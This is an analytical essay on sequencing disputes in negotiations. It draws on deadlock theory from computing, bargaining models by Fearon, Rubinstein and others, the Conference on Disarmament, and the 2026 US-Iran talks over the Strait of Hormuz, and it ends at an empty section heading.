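# Sequencing disputes in multilateral negotiations and how AI agents might resolve them

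## What a sequencing dispute is

A sequencing dispute is a disagreement in a negotiation over what must come first. Each party will talk, sign or act only after another party has moved or another issue has been addressed, so nobody begins. These disputes arise in ceasefire talks, trade rounds and arms control, and some last for decades. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a 65-member body that works by consensus, finished negotiating its last treaty, the nuclear test ban, in August 1996. In most years since then, its members have failed to agree even on a programme of work. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*, one cause is that some countries have tried to tie progress in one area to progress in others. Computer scientists have known a similar problem since the 1960s, when programs sharing one machine began to block each other.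 Software agents that bargain for people, firms or states could block each other in the same way.

### A circle of three

Take three neighbouring states. State A controls a dam upstream of C. State B controls a border crossing that A's exporters need, and B also owes money to C. A will release more water to C only after B has reopened the crossing. B will reopen it only after C has written off part of the debt, and C will write off the debt only after A has released the water.

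Suppose each of three states loses 1 unit by making a concession, and the state that receives it gains 3. If all three make their concessions, each has a net gain of 2. But a state that makes its concession and receives nothing in return loses 1, so none of them goes ahead, and each ends up with 0 instead of 2.

The dispute can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each state and an arrow from each state to the one it is waiting for. The arrows run from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, and this closed loop is the deadlock. A line of waiting states, however long, does not cause a deadlock, because the state at the end can act without waiting. If C were willing to write off the debt unconditionally, its arrow would disappear, and C would act, then B, then A. A fourth state, D, that was waiting for A would also be stuck, but a mediator could not break the deadlock by making D more flexible,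 because D is not part of the loop.

The dots in the picture can also stand for issues. Water is to be settled only after the crossing, the crossing only after the debt, and the debt only after water. This version is more useful in a large forum, where dozens of states may group around a few issues.

Two states in a standoff each hold something the other wants, so they could conceivably swap. No pair in the circle of three can make such a swap. A could give C water, but C has nothing that A wants, and the other two pairs have the same problem. Unless someone offers side payments, any solution must involve all three parties at once.

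### Discussed first, agreed first, carried out first

People who argue about "what comes first" can mean quite different things, and press reports often run them together.

The parties to a sequencing dispute may disagree about the order of discussion, agreement or performance. In the US-Iran talks of 2026, the order of discussion was in dispute. Iran wanted to talk about the Strait of Hormuz before the nuclear question, while the United States wanted to discuss both together, according to Phoenix TV's *美伊谈判陷僵局，双方军事施压寻求让步* (2026). The order of agreement was at issue in February 2014, when the Syrian government wanted an understanding on terrorism before it would speak about a transitional government at all, as the UN mediator Lakhdar Brahimi explained in UN Geneva's *Transcript of press conference by Joint Special Representative for Syria* (2014). The order of performance concerns who carries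 out their side of a deal first. Iran made a demand of this kind when it asked for its frozen assets in the opening phase of any deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran demands billions in frozen assets as condition for agreement with US*.

The order in which parties discuss issues, the order in which they agree on them and the order in which they carry out their commitments can all differ. Parties can discuss water before debt and still sign both agreements on the same afternoon. They can also sign everything at once and then quarrel for years over who withdraws its troops first. The problem for the three states above is the order of performance, since A gives up something by releasing the water and almost nothing by talking about it. When parties fight over the agenda, they must believe that the order of discussion will affect the order of agreement, or that letting a subject onto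 the agenda already concedes something. Negotiators often try to settle such matters before formal talks open. *Processes for Impasse Resolution* (Wagner, 1991) describes a kind of workshop in which mid-level officials draw up the agenda in advance and weigh the effects of putting easy, hard or confidence-building issues first.

### Some terms

A *precondition* is something a party demands before it will negotiate. Pakistan has set one at the Conference on Disarmament. Reaching Critical Will's *Another draft programme of work* recorded in 2013 that Pakistan had repeatedly refused any programme of work that left existing stockpiles out of the mandate for a treaty on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons.

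*Linkage* means making agreement on one issue depend on another, and it has a long history in arms control. A party can link issues without setting a precondition for talks: A might discuss water all year and still refuse to sign anything until it has the crossing. Parties may also argue over how linked issues rank. In 2000 Bangladesh, which was chairing the Conference on Disarmament, proposed special coordinators for nuclear disarmament and for the arms race in space, but only a presidential statement on a fissile material ban. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that no formula for the three subjects could be found.

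In *issue-by-issue negotiation* the parties settle one issue after another. In a *package deal* they negotiate and settle all the issues together. The single undertaking used in trade rounds is a strict package deal in which no part binds anyone until everyone accepts the whole. The *disagreement outcome* is what each party has if there is no deal. It is zero for everyone in the river example, but in real talks it can range from a comfortable status quo to war.

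Writers on diplomacy use the word *deadlock* loosely. The political scientist Amrita Narlikar calls deadlocks the still points of all negotiation in her *Introduction* (online 2012) to *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations* (2010), a book she edited. Andrew Gamble's chapter in the same book, *The politics of deadlocks* (2010), defines the word most plainly, as "a position in which it is impossible to proceed or act". Gamble adds that an impasse can be rational if a party's best alternative to a deal is better than what the others are offering.

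The book's sense of the word therefore covers standstills whether or not a good bargain was available. Here it means only a state in which no party makes a further move although some available deal would leave all of them better off. If C valued the water at less than the cost of writing off the debt, the three-way exchange would leave C worse off. Unless another deal would benefit all three, the standstill would then be an ordinary disagreement. Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues made the same distinction in a 2022 article quoted in Training Magazine's *When Talks Break Down*. They count both situations as impasses but name them separately. *Stalemate*, from InforMEA, the UN's portal on environmental treaties, defines a stalemate as a point with no progress and no solution in sight. That definition fits a circular wait badly, because all the parties may see the solution.

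Contributors to Narlikar's book tested six explanations for deadlock, listed in the University of Cambridge's account of the work: a preference for some alternative to agreement, uncertainty that feeds mistrust, an even balance of power, badly designed institutions, concern about fairness, and domestic pressure. The narrower definition excludes the first. The contributors most often blamed the balance of power, followed closely by domestic pressure. Sequencing is not on the list and probably should not be, because a loop of waiting parties is the form a blockage takes, and mistrust or a consensus rule may have caused it.

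### The computing account

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) surveyed deadlock, then a growing problem in operating system design. A computer runs several tasks at once, and they share its files, drives and memory. One task may need the disk while a second task controls it and waits for the first to finish updating a file. Neither can continue, even though the computer has enough resources for both. A deadlock like this arises only when four conditions hold at once, and each has a counterpart in negotiation.

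| Condition | In a computer | In a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive resources | Only one task at a time can use the file or drive | Only A can release the water; only one issue can stand first on the agenda |
| Holding while waiting | A task keeps what it has while it asks for more | Each state keeps back its own concession until it receives another |
| No forced release | Nothing can take a resource from a task before the task has finished with it | No higher authority can make a state concede |
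| Circular wait | Each task wants something that the next task in the ring holds | A waits for B, B for C, C for A |

Coffman and colleagues also draw the graph with resources as the dots, much like the version with issues above. (UIC's *Deadlocks*, a set of university course notes, states the circular wait in terms of the processes instead, like the arrows between A, B and C.) If there is only one of each resource and the other three conditions hold, a loop in the graph is necessary and sufficient for a deadlock. If there are several interchangeable copies of a resource, a loop is still necessary but no longer sufficient. In the river case, if A's exporters were equally happy with a crossing into some fifth country, the graph would still contain the loop through B, but A could stop waiting for B.

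Because all four conditions are necessary, removing any one of them prevents the deadlock. Coffman and colleagues describe three remedies from an engineer named Havender. The first is for a task to request everything it needs at once and not start until it has it all. This is the computing version of the package deal, and it can be wasteful because some of those resources may sit unused for long periods. The second is for a task that is refused a resource to release what it already holds and start again, much as a state might lift its own condition when it sees that the others will not lift theirs. The third is to number all the resources and let every task request them only in that order, which makes a loop impossible. Negotiators would call this a fixed agenda. A programmer can use almost any numbering, but the order is what the states disagree about.

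That leaves exclusivity, which designers cannot remove everywhere, since two tasks must not rewrite the same file at once. A place on an agenda is easier to share than a file. At Geneva in 2014, Brahimi suggested that the Syrian parties discuss violence and the transitional government in parallel, according to a transcript from the office of the UN Special Envoy for Syria. Later he offered to alternate days between violence and terrorism and the transitional body, knowing that neither subject would be finished in a day. An operating system shares a processor in much the same way, by stopping one task midway, saving its place and letting another run.

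The government's refusal shows where the comparison with computers starts to fail. Unlike a blocked program, a state chooses to wait and can stop whenever it likes. An operating system can also break a deadlock by ending one of the tasks, and Coffman and colleagues describe a procedure for finding the least disruptive set of resources to seize. No mediator has that power over governments. The operating system also has a record of what each task holds and has requested, whereas a mediator has to draw the graph from what the parties say about themselves, so some of the arrows may be false.

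### Sincere demands and pretexts

A party that wants no deal at all can conceal this by demanding a particular order, because such a demand is easy to make and sounds reasonable. Let v₁ be the value to a party of a deal in the order it asks for, and v₂ the value of the same deal in the order the other side wants, with the disagreement outcome set at zero. For a party with a sincere concern about order, v₁ is above zero and v₂ is below it, while for a party using order as cover, both are below zero. Both parties will reject the other side's order, so an observer can't distinguish them by that rejection alone. They behave differently only when they are offered the order they asked for, which the sincere party accepts and the insincere party meets with a new condition. However, making that offer may require the other side to give up the very thing it is afraid to concede.

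The Syrian talks show how hard it is to interpret the evidence. The government accepted a four-point agenda with the transitional body as its second item, then refused Brahimi's offer of alternate days. The opposition concluded, with some reason, that the government never meant to discuss the transitional body. TASS's *Government delegation to discuss Geneva communique step by step* reported that days earlier the deputy foreign minister, Faisal al-Mekdad, had called for a step-by-step discussion starting with terrorism, and had also said that the transitional body "is not on the agenda and never was". A government that only wanted to discuss the transitional body later would have had no need to deny that it was on the agenda. But Brahimi's offer was a compromise that gave terrorism the first day without the prior understanding the government had asked for. A sincere party might have refused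 it too, so the evidence supports a strong suspicion but doesn't prove it.

Demands differ in whether they have a clear end point. "Write off a fifth of the debt" has one that anybody can check. Mekdad's formula, "Violence must be stopped first", has none unless the parties also agree on who decides that it has stopped. Without that agreement, the party making the demand can keep the second issue waiting for as long as it likes. The disagreement outcome also matters, because a government that is gaining ground while the talks are stalled has less reason to want progress.

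When one side drops its condition, outsiders can sometimes learn whether the other side objects to the order of the talks or to the subject itself. China had long tied talks on a fissile material ban to equal treatment for weapons in space. In August 2003 it loosened that link and accepted a work programme proposed by five ambassadors. The Acronym Institute reported that the chief remaining obstacle was American opposition to dealing with the space issue in substance. The United States therefore objected to the subject itself, and reordering the agenda would not have met its objection. China's position is less clear, because it gave up almost nothing if it expected Washington to keep refusing.

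## Why neither side will move first

Two parties can both want a deal and intend to honour it, yet still fail to begin. Suppose each has one concession to make, which lowers the giver's payoff by 2 and raises the receiver's by 5. If both concede, each ends up 3 better off. But they can't act at the same time, perhaps because one has mines to clear and the other has ships to recall, so one has to go first.

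### The risk of going first

The party that moves first is certain to lose 2. If it estimates a probability p that the other side will reciprocate, it expects 5p in return, so it gains on average only if 5p > 2, or p > 0.4. A government that puts the chance at one in three will not move first, even if the other side fully intends to deliver, because it can act only on its own estimate.

Once the second party has its 5, delivering would cost it 2 and bring it nothing new. If the two never expect to deal again, the second party does better to keep the 5 than to deliver and end up with 3, and a first party that foresees this will put p near zero. The prospect of later exchanges makes delivery more likely. Suppose the parties can repeat the exchange every year, the relationship survives each year with probability d, and a single failure to deliver ends it. Cheating then saves 2 now but forfeits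 3 in every later year, an expected loss of 3d/(1 − d). The second party will deliver if d is above 0.4, which is again the ratio of the cost to the benefit.

More parties make the first move riskier. In a ring of three, like the river states, the first mover gets its benefit only if both others follow. If each follows independently with probability q, the first mover needs q² > 0.4, so q must be above roughly 0.63. In a ring of five, q must be above roughly 0.8.

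### Lost leverage and hold-up

So far, the first mover's only loss has been the 2 it gives up by conceding. If other issues remain open, it also loses leverage, L, because it can no longer withhold the concession when those issues come up. If the other side reciprocates, it gives up leverage too, which may offset part of the first mover's loss. If that is worth M to the first mover, going first is worthwhile only if p(5 + M) > 2 + L.

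| Leverage the first mover loses (L) | p needed if the other side keeps all its leverage (M = 0) | p needed if the other side gives up as much (M = L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 3 | No p is high enough | 0.63 |

A side that gives up leverage first needs more confidence that the other will reciprocate, even if both would give up the same amount, because its own loss is certain and the other side may keep its leverage. The loss is smaller if the first mover can easily reverse the concession. For example, a navy that has lifted a blockade can threaten to restore it, but that possibility also makes the concession worth less to the blockaded country.

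The first mover can lose even if it is sure that the other side will deliver eventually. Once the second party has received its 5, it can reopen the terms and ask to be paid for the concession it still owes. That concession costs it 2 and is worth 5 to the first mover, so dividing the gain of 3 evenly would put the price at 3.5. The first mover would pay and finish with 5 − 2 − 3.5, or −0.5, because refusing would leave it with −2. Economists call this hold-up, and a party that expects it never makes the first concession.

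Both difficulties stem from a commitment problem, in which a party can't make a believable promise to do something it will later have reason not to do. A firm can sign a contract and sue if the other side breaks it. Governments seldom have a court that both sides will obey, but some have placed assets in escrow, as in the Algiers Accords of 1981, or divided the exchange into steps, as in the Iran nuclear deal of 2015.

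### Why a long future can delay agreement

In the 1980s, many theorists of international cooperation expected a long common future to solve most of this problem, because a state that cheated would have more to lose later. The political scientist James Fearon accepted their reasoning about cheating but argued that a long future also creates a difficulty. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that must first settle on one of two deals and then keep to it. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Until one gives way, both suffer from having no agreement.

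Take the second stage first. Let z be the yearly value of the chosen deal to state 1, and a the larger yearly amount it would get by cheating while the other side still cooperated. Let c₁ be its yearly cost if cooperation breaks down, Δ the time the other side needs to detect and answer cheating, and r the rate at which it discounts the future, so that a small r means a long view. If cheating ends cooperation for good, state 1 will keep to the deal as long as

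rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)].

The same test applies to State 2, with its own cost c₂ and 1 − z in place of z. Patience and quick detection therefore make a deal easier to enforce, as the earlier theorists argued.

Patience has the opposite effect in the first stage. Let the two deals be worth x and y to state 1, with x the larger. (They could be the same concessions in two different orders, with x the value of performing last.) If the states don't settle at once, the average delay before one of them gives in is

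(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

As the discount rate r shrinks, the delay grows without limit. A patient state puts more value on the years it would enjoy the better deal, and it loses less by conceding next month rather than today. In Fearon's numerical example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. The average delay is one year, and the states agree within the first year about 63 per cent of the time. By the same formula, halving the discount rate would raise the average delay to two years and reduce the chance of agreement in the first year to about 39 per cent.

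These figures come from the least efficient equilibrium of the game, and in others the states settle sooner. The model also allows only two deals. Real negotiators can usually compromise, and in standard models that allow this, parties who know each other's costs agree immediately. Fearon concedes this but points out that long standoffs can still occur when the parties are unsure of each other's costs. The argument therefore explains why some patient states get stuck, but doesn't imply that all of them will.

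In larger groups, a state that holds out risks the others making a deal without it. Fearon treats this risk as working much like impatience. When talks on the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany could credibly threaten Britain with a separate arrangement. Such a threat does not work against a state whose participation is essential, and under a consensus rule like the Conference on Disarmament's, every member is essential to a decision.

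Fearon's article also quotes an explanation of why a government might keep its leverage even at a cost. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and he expected the Soviet Union to tire first. He considered military potential the United States' greatest source of bargaining power, "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished".

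### Preconditions as signals and promises

A government that can easily wait for a deal wants the other side to know it. Saying so doesn't help, because a government desperate for a deal would say the same. Waiting is more convincing because it hurts a desperate government more. Fearon works out an example in which each state's yearly loss from having no deal is between 1 and 2, and only that state knows its own figure. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state with a loss of 2 gives in immediately. Unless the other side concedes first, a state with a loss of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a loss of 1.1 for about seventeen.

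A precondition can signal that a government can bear to go without talks. By refusing to talk until the other side has acted, the government gives up whatever talks might have brought. The signal is weak if the government expected nothing from the talks anyway.

Preconditions also work as promises to people at home. A leader who has announced that there will be no talks under blockade suffers political damage, D, by talking under blockade. In the calculation above, D counts against going first just as lost leverage does, so with M = 0 and L = 0 the condition becomes 5p > 2 + D, and a D of 3 rules out the first move. The leader may intend this, since an opponent who knows that the leader can't retreat has more reason to give way. But if both leaders make such announcements before either has heard the other's, each has made its own retreat too damaging, and neither can benefit from the other's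 difficulty.

### The US-Iran talks of 2026

All of these pressures affected the 2026 talks between the United States and Iran. Because the talks were bilateral and run through mediators, the mechanism is easier to see than it would be in a large conference.

On 28 February, after about three weeks of negotiation, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded with missiles and drones and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf and a main route for the world's oil. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April failed, and the United States then blockaded Iran by sea. Through the spring, Iran would ease its hold on the strait only if the United States lifted the blockade, and the United States would ease the blockade only if Iran opened the strait.

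A memorandum in June dealt with this by pairing the two. According to the text in ARY News' *US releases full text of US-Iran MOU* (2026), the United States was to start removing the blockade on signing and finish within 30 days. Meanwhile, it would let traffic through in proportion to the shipping that Iran restored. Iran was to use its "best efforts" to give commercial vessels safe passage, free of charge for 60 days only, and to have traffic fully running within 30 days, after clearing mines. Neither side had to complete its half first. But the two paragraphs on shipping do not specify who would count the ships or judge whether Iran's efforts were good enough.

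The United States and Iran left the harder matters to 60 days of talks, which they could extend by agreement. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. According to Gulf News' *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), the two sides still had to agree on whether and how Iran could keep enriching uranium, and on how to dispose of what it had already enriched, at minimum by diluting it on site under international inspection. The United States promised to end its sanctions on a schedule that would be part of the final deal, and to withdraw its forces from Iran's vicinity within 30 days after that deal. Each side therefore kept substantial leverage for the second stage. The United States gave up some of its leverage early through a waiver that let Iran sell its oil at once, which the Associated Press called a major concession in WPLG's *US and Iran sign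 initial deal to end war* (2026).

Sources disagree about when the parties signed. On 15 June, ABC News' *Trump, Iran agree to memorandum of understanding opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that a ceremony was expected in Switzerland on Friday 19 June. The Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump signed on Wednesday 17 June, while Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) dates the signing to 18 June and counts the 60 days from then to 17 August. The 17th is the better date for Trump's own signature because the Associated Press reported it at the time, and the one-day difference did not affect what followed.

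The memorandum broke down in stages and was over by mid-July, about a month before the 60 days ran out, so the date of its collapse depends on which event one counts. In *Why Washington and Tehran keep talking past each other* (2026), an analysis for Axios, Ravid writes that it collapsed "within days" and that, by the American account, Iran attacked shipping soon after the signing. Open fighting resumed on 8 July. Iran announced over the weekend of 11 and 12 July that it was closing the strait, and Trump announced the return of the blockade on Monday the 13th, according to MarineLink's *Trump Reinstates Hormuz Blockade After New Clashes With Iran* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets* (2026) dates the blockade itself to the 14th. The renewed blockade removed the last remaining American concession, according to ABC News' *Trump's Strait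 of Hormuz blockade erases the last concession to Iran* (2026).

Each government blames the other. The United States says Iran broke the memorandum by attacking ships in the strait. Trump went further, saying that Iran systematically violates every agreement it reaches, according to Israel National News' *Trump's dramatic announcment* (2026). Iranian state media said the United States was unwilling to honour its commitments and had blocked any diplomatic way out. PressTV's *After US policy whiplash, Iran sets the rules in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cited an exchange of fire early on 12 July as the latest proof. President Masoud Pezeshkian later said the United States had attacked Iran three times despite having signed.

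These accounts are compatible, because Iran had promised safe passage and both governments had promised not to use force, so each could have broken a different clause. Iran announced the closure of the strait before Trump announced the return of the blockade, but by then the two sides had been exchanging fire for days, and the published accounts don't establish who broke the terms first. In Fearon's model, a state detects cheating after a lag and then retaliates. A deal that relies on the threat of retaliation can't last long when both governments describe their own actions as the retaliation, as they did in the Gulf.

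After this, any estimate of p was bound to be low. Ravid calls mistrust the fundamental impediment and reports that the Iranians say Trump had already cheated them twice by attacking during negotiations. Many in the Iranian government, he adds, regard talks as cover for the next surprise attack. American officials doubt that Iran's negotiators can bind the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to the supreme leader. That doubt would keep p low even if the Americans trusted the negotiators themselves. In August, Al-Monitor's *How failing US-Iran diplomacy is giving way to fresh confrontation* (2026) described an impasse, with Iran dismissing reports of secret talks. The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026) reported that in mid-September Iran was again making the reopening of the strait depend on its demands being met.

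In late September, negotiators in New York discussed a phased plan. Its first stage, much like June's, would open the strait in exchange for an end to the blockade and perhaps access to frozen Iranian assets. *US, Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz and end US blockade* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, cites two Iranians, two regional officials and two Western diplomats, who said the main obstacle was that neither side was willing to give up its leverage first. Washington wanted pressure to produce concessions, and Tehran wanted the pressure removed before it made any.

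The American midterm elections of 3 November added a commitment problem. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, told Reuters that Trump had more reason to make a deal before the vote, when lower petrol prices would help him, and would be freer afterwards to increase the pressure or consider force. This gave Iran a reason to settle early, while it had something Trump wanted, but also a reason to doubt that he would keep to the settlement after the election. Ross put the chance of a deal before the election at 30 per cent. By 29 September the talks had produced little and neither side would budge (Ravid, 2026, *U.S.-Iran talks yield little, raising odds of renewed combat*).

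In the October dispute over the agenda, Iran wanted to discuss the strait before the nuclear question. The prospect of losing leverage plausibly explains the dispute. An early settlement on the strait would have ended the blockade, which Ross described as strangling Iran, before Iran had conceded anything on enrichment. The Americans would have entered the nuclear talks with sanctions and the threat of force but without their most effective means of pressure. Iran would have given up leverage too, but July had shown how quickly it could close the strait again. The United States could also restore its blockade quickly, so the asymmetry was smaller than either side's rhetoric implied.

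Domestic politics made retreat more difficult. Ravid reports that critics at home had pushed Iran's negotiators into a harder line, and quotes the analyst Karim Sadjadpour, who says the Persian word for a compromiser is practically a slur. The right pressed Trump to make no deal, and the left mocked him over the deal he might make. He had backed away from more moderate positions several times in eighteen months, including once in the week of the article.

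The election passed without an agreement. On 22 November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called reopening the strait "not difficult" but said that the blockade must be lifted (Hindustan Times, *US-Iran talks*, 2026). Five days later he insisted that Iran's demands be met before any reopening (Benari, *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*, 2026). On 5 December he told a forum in Qatar that Iran's plan still stood and that its demands were those of the June memorandum. In an interview published that day, a commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said that only five or six ships a day were getting through the strait, where about 120 a day had passed before the war. PressTV's *Iran ready to swiftly reopen Strait of Hormuz if US meets demands* (2026) repeated the offer on 6 December, along with a call for Washington to rebuild trust. The next day, ABC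 News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and continuing strikes, with the blockade still in force.

### Are the two sides' aims simply incompatible?

There is a simpler explanation for all of this. Perhaps no deal exists that both governments would prefer to the standoff, and the argument over order is only a symptom. Fearon quotes a warning to this effect from the political scientist Kenneth Oye, who advised scholars to suspect that there is no mutual interest before they puzzle over why the parties failed to realise one. (Oye used the word "deadlock" for the absence of mutual interest, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning here.)

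Considerable evidence supports this view. Ravid writes that the root causes "may be irreconcilable". Trump wanted a grand accord that would remake the region, while the Iranians wanted a narrow truce. Sadjadpour thinks the Islamic Republic's whole identity rests on confrontation with the United States. Trump told Time that what Iran was prepared to do was "not good enough" and that he doubted there could ever be peace. In August, *Iran's Leaders Now Doubt a Peace Deal Is Possible* (Batmanghelidj, 2026) reported similar pessimism in Tehran, drawing on conversations with Iranian officials and analysts. The Korea Times published an assessment that Iran might postpone its demand for tolls in the strait but would never give up administrative control. Trump had declared the United States the strait's guardian in July and announced a 20 per cent charge on cargo.

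Some of this evidence fits the commitment problem equally well. A government that expects the other side to break any agreement will also doubt that peace is possible, whatever the two sides want. Fearon's model predicts that such governments will bargain half-heartedly or settle for vague frameworks, and the nuclear paragraphs in June were vague.

The case for incompatible aims is weak for the narrow exchange, reopening the strait in return for lifting the blockade, as distinct from the final settlement. Both governments accepted that exchange in June, and in December Araghchi still called the memorandum an available basis for talks. The standoff was reducing Iran's oil revenue and raising petrol prices in the United States. Iran also showed some flexibility in September, when regional sources said it would move its demand for tolls out of the main agreement and into an attachment, although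 the Gulf states rejected tolls in any form. A deal better than the standoff for both sides probably existed, so their failure to return to the exchange looks like a real deadlock rather than a conflict of aims.

The evidence on the nuclear question is much thinner. Sysoev (2026), in *Все хотели мира, война была неизбежна*, a Russian newspaper's summary of Axios reporting, says negotiators had found some common ground on easing sanctions in return for nuclear concessions. Araghchi also spoke of overlapping demands, but he had an interest in sounding reasonable. The June memorandum could have been a test, because it gave Iran roughly the order it later asked for, with the strait first and the nuclear terms afterwards. It collapsed after about three weeks, too early to show whether the two sides could have agreed on enrichment. If they couldn't have, the exchange over the strait would also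 be harder, because each government would be giving up pressure it expected to need again.

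## How the order of issues changes the bargain

Much of the quarrel between Washington and Tehran over their agenda comes from the fear of losing leverage. But the order of issues can change what each side gets even when both sides trust each other completely.

### Two fishing grounds

Two states, A and B, share two fishing grounds, each with a yearly quota of 10 units. A values northern fish at 2 a unit and southern fish at 1, while B values them the other way round. If they split each ground equally, each state gets a catch it values at 15. If A takes all the northern quota and B all the southern, each gets a catch it values at 20. To reach the better deal, they have to negotiate both grounds together, a simple form of linkage, because A will give up the south only in exchange for the north.

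Suppose they take the grounds one at a time instead. Economists usually analyse such talks with *alternating offers*, a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. One party proposes a division, the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay, and they continue until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by δ, a number slightly below 1. Call the proposer's share of a single prize s. The responder could refuse, wait a round and claim s as the next proposer, which is worth δs today, so the proposer has to offer exactly that much. The responder's share is therefore 1 − s = δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9 the proposer gets about 53 per cent, and the shares approach one half as the parties become more patient. Because both can work this out in advance, the responder accepts the first offer.

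Now suppose the states settle the north first. Each agreement takes effect as soon as they reach it, and a coin toss decides who makes the opening offer on the south. Both know that they will split the south equally, which is worth 5 to A and 10 to B, and that any delay over the north will postpone those gains too. With an equal split of the north, each would have 15 in all, so each would lose 0.15 from a delay that shrinks everything by 1 per cent. To avoid that loss, B would give up 0.15 units of northern fish, but A would give up only 0.075 because each unit is worth 2 to A, so B concedes more.

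If both are very patient, they settle on the division that maximizes the product of their two totals. If A gets x units of the north, that product is (2x + 5)(20 − x), which is largest at x = 8.75.

| Procedure | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of each ground | 15 | 15 |
| North first, then south | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| South first, then north | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| Both grounds together | 20 | 20 |

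Each state does best when the talks start with the territory it values most. But neither order is efficient. After north-first talks, B could trade its last 1.25 units of the north for one unit of the south. A would have 24 and B 12, and both would be better off.

*The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (Fershtman, 1990) analyses players who disagree about which issues matter most. It identifies the agenda each player prefers and shows that the outcome need not be efficient. This explains why negotiators bargain about the agenda first.

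The table also shows when they will do so. A state that is certain to control the agenda has no reason to accept a package, since A gets 22.5 from its own order and only 20 from the package. A state with an even chance of winning the fight over the agenda can expect about 16.9, and should take the package. Leaving aside any losses from the fight itself, a state does better by rejecting the package only if its chance of winning is above 78 per cent. If two states both put their chances above that level, both will reject the package, although at least one must be wrong.

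These figures depend heavily on the rule that each agreement takes effect immediately. If neither takes effect until both are complete, very patient states end up with 20 each in either order. Once A has the whole north on paper, it still can't fish there until B signs on the south, and B can use that to claim the whole south. But delaying when agreements take effect doesn't always make the order irrelevant. The agenda can still affect what Fershtman's players get, even though, as Flamini points out in *First Things First?*, they also wait until the end for their gains.

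### When packages should win

The order of issues matters even when the states are extremely patient, which is the case that the 22.5 and 11.25 in the table describe. Extreme patience does remove the advantage of making the first offer. Inderst (1998), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda* (published in 2000), likewise found that an imposed agenda can matter even to very patient players.

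Inderst then let the players choose which issues to bargain over. They should choose packages, because packages save time and let them use every available trade. In the fishing example, a state that may propose any combination at any moment will not pass up a swap worth 1.5 to one side and 0.75 to the other.

Even then, long delays can occur if some issues are strictly controversial, meaning that any change from the status quo leaves one side worse off. A party can accept a loss on such an issue only if the rest of the package compensates it. The model doesn't determine a single amount of compensation, and the parties may hold out for different amounts.

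The case for packages therefore rests on the demanding assumptions that both sides know what every issue is worth to the other and can handle all the issues at once. Flamini observes that departmental meetings and talks between firms and unions usually go through issues one by one, partly because people can't deal with many subjects at the same time.

### Reasons to take one issue at a time

A package is less attractive when nobody is sure that every issue in it contains a gain. *All in good time* (Heifetz and Ponsati, 2007) gives two reasons. Suppose A and B would both clearly benefit from sharing data on fish stocks, but neither knows whether joint patrols would be worth their cost to the other. A package might tie a good deal on data to a bad one on patrols. It would also delay the data sharing while the two sides worked out what the patrols were worth. If sharing data is worth 3 a year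 to each state and talks on patrols take four years, each loses about 12 by waiting for the package. The paper shows that parties who can offer either single issues or packages may well choose to negotiate issue by issue.

Some practitioners say that starting with easy issues builds trust and momentum. Others prefer to start with a hard one, because they think the easy ones are pointless if the hard one fails. In *The Game of Negotiations*, Busch and Horstmann (1999) found a reason unrelated to trust for starting with the easy issue.

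In their model, a buyer and a seller bargain over two goods. Both know what the first is worth to the buyer, but only the buyer knows whether the second is worth a lot or a little. Talks about the second good may therefore drag on, which makes it the hard issue. A buyer who values it little wants to prove this to get a lower price, but a keen buyer would make the same claim. The reluctant buyer can prove it by paying generously for the first good and recovering the money later through a low price on the second. A keen buyer loses more by waiting for the second good, and so will not copy this.

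If each sale goes through as soon as the two agree on it, this works only when the easy good comes first. In the reverse order, the last good is one whose value both know, so the seller's opinion of the buyer no longer affects its price. If no goods change hands until both prices are fixed, difficulty no longer matters. In that case, if the order matters at all, the larger issue goes first, because only a large issue leaves room for a convincing concession. Busch and Horstmann also find that both parties prefer to carry out each agreement as they reach it. This finding depends on neither party being able to reopen a settled issue.

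Laboratory evidence is less favorable to the issue-by-issue approach. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had pairs of people bargain by computer over three items, of which on average half were worth trading. Some pairs could make offers on any combination of items, and others only on one item at a time. The experimenters also varied what the players knew. In the most interesting condition, players learned how much they could gain in total but not which items the gain would come from.

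In this condition, pairs who could bundle issues did almost as well as pairs who knew everything, while pairs who could not did about as badly as pairs who knew nothing. Players who had to go item by item even reached fewer agreements when they knew the total. So uncertainty about individual issues, which Heifetz and Ponsati treat as a reason to separate them, need not prevent a package deal if the parties roughly know what the whole package is worth.

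The players nevertheless tended to start with single items and turn to bundles later. Bochet and colleagues advise against this, because an early deal on part of the agenda leaves less to trade afterwards. Information also did some harm, because when both players knew that the total gain was large, they took more risks and argued over what would be a fair share. Two people in an experiment can also keep three items in mind, but delegates at a world conference can't do the same with hundreds of bracketed paragraphs.

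### Orders that both sides prefer

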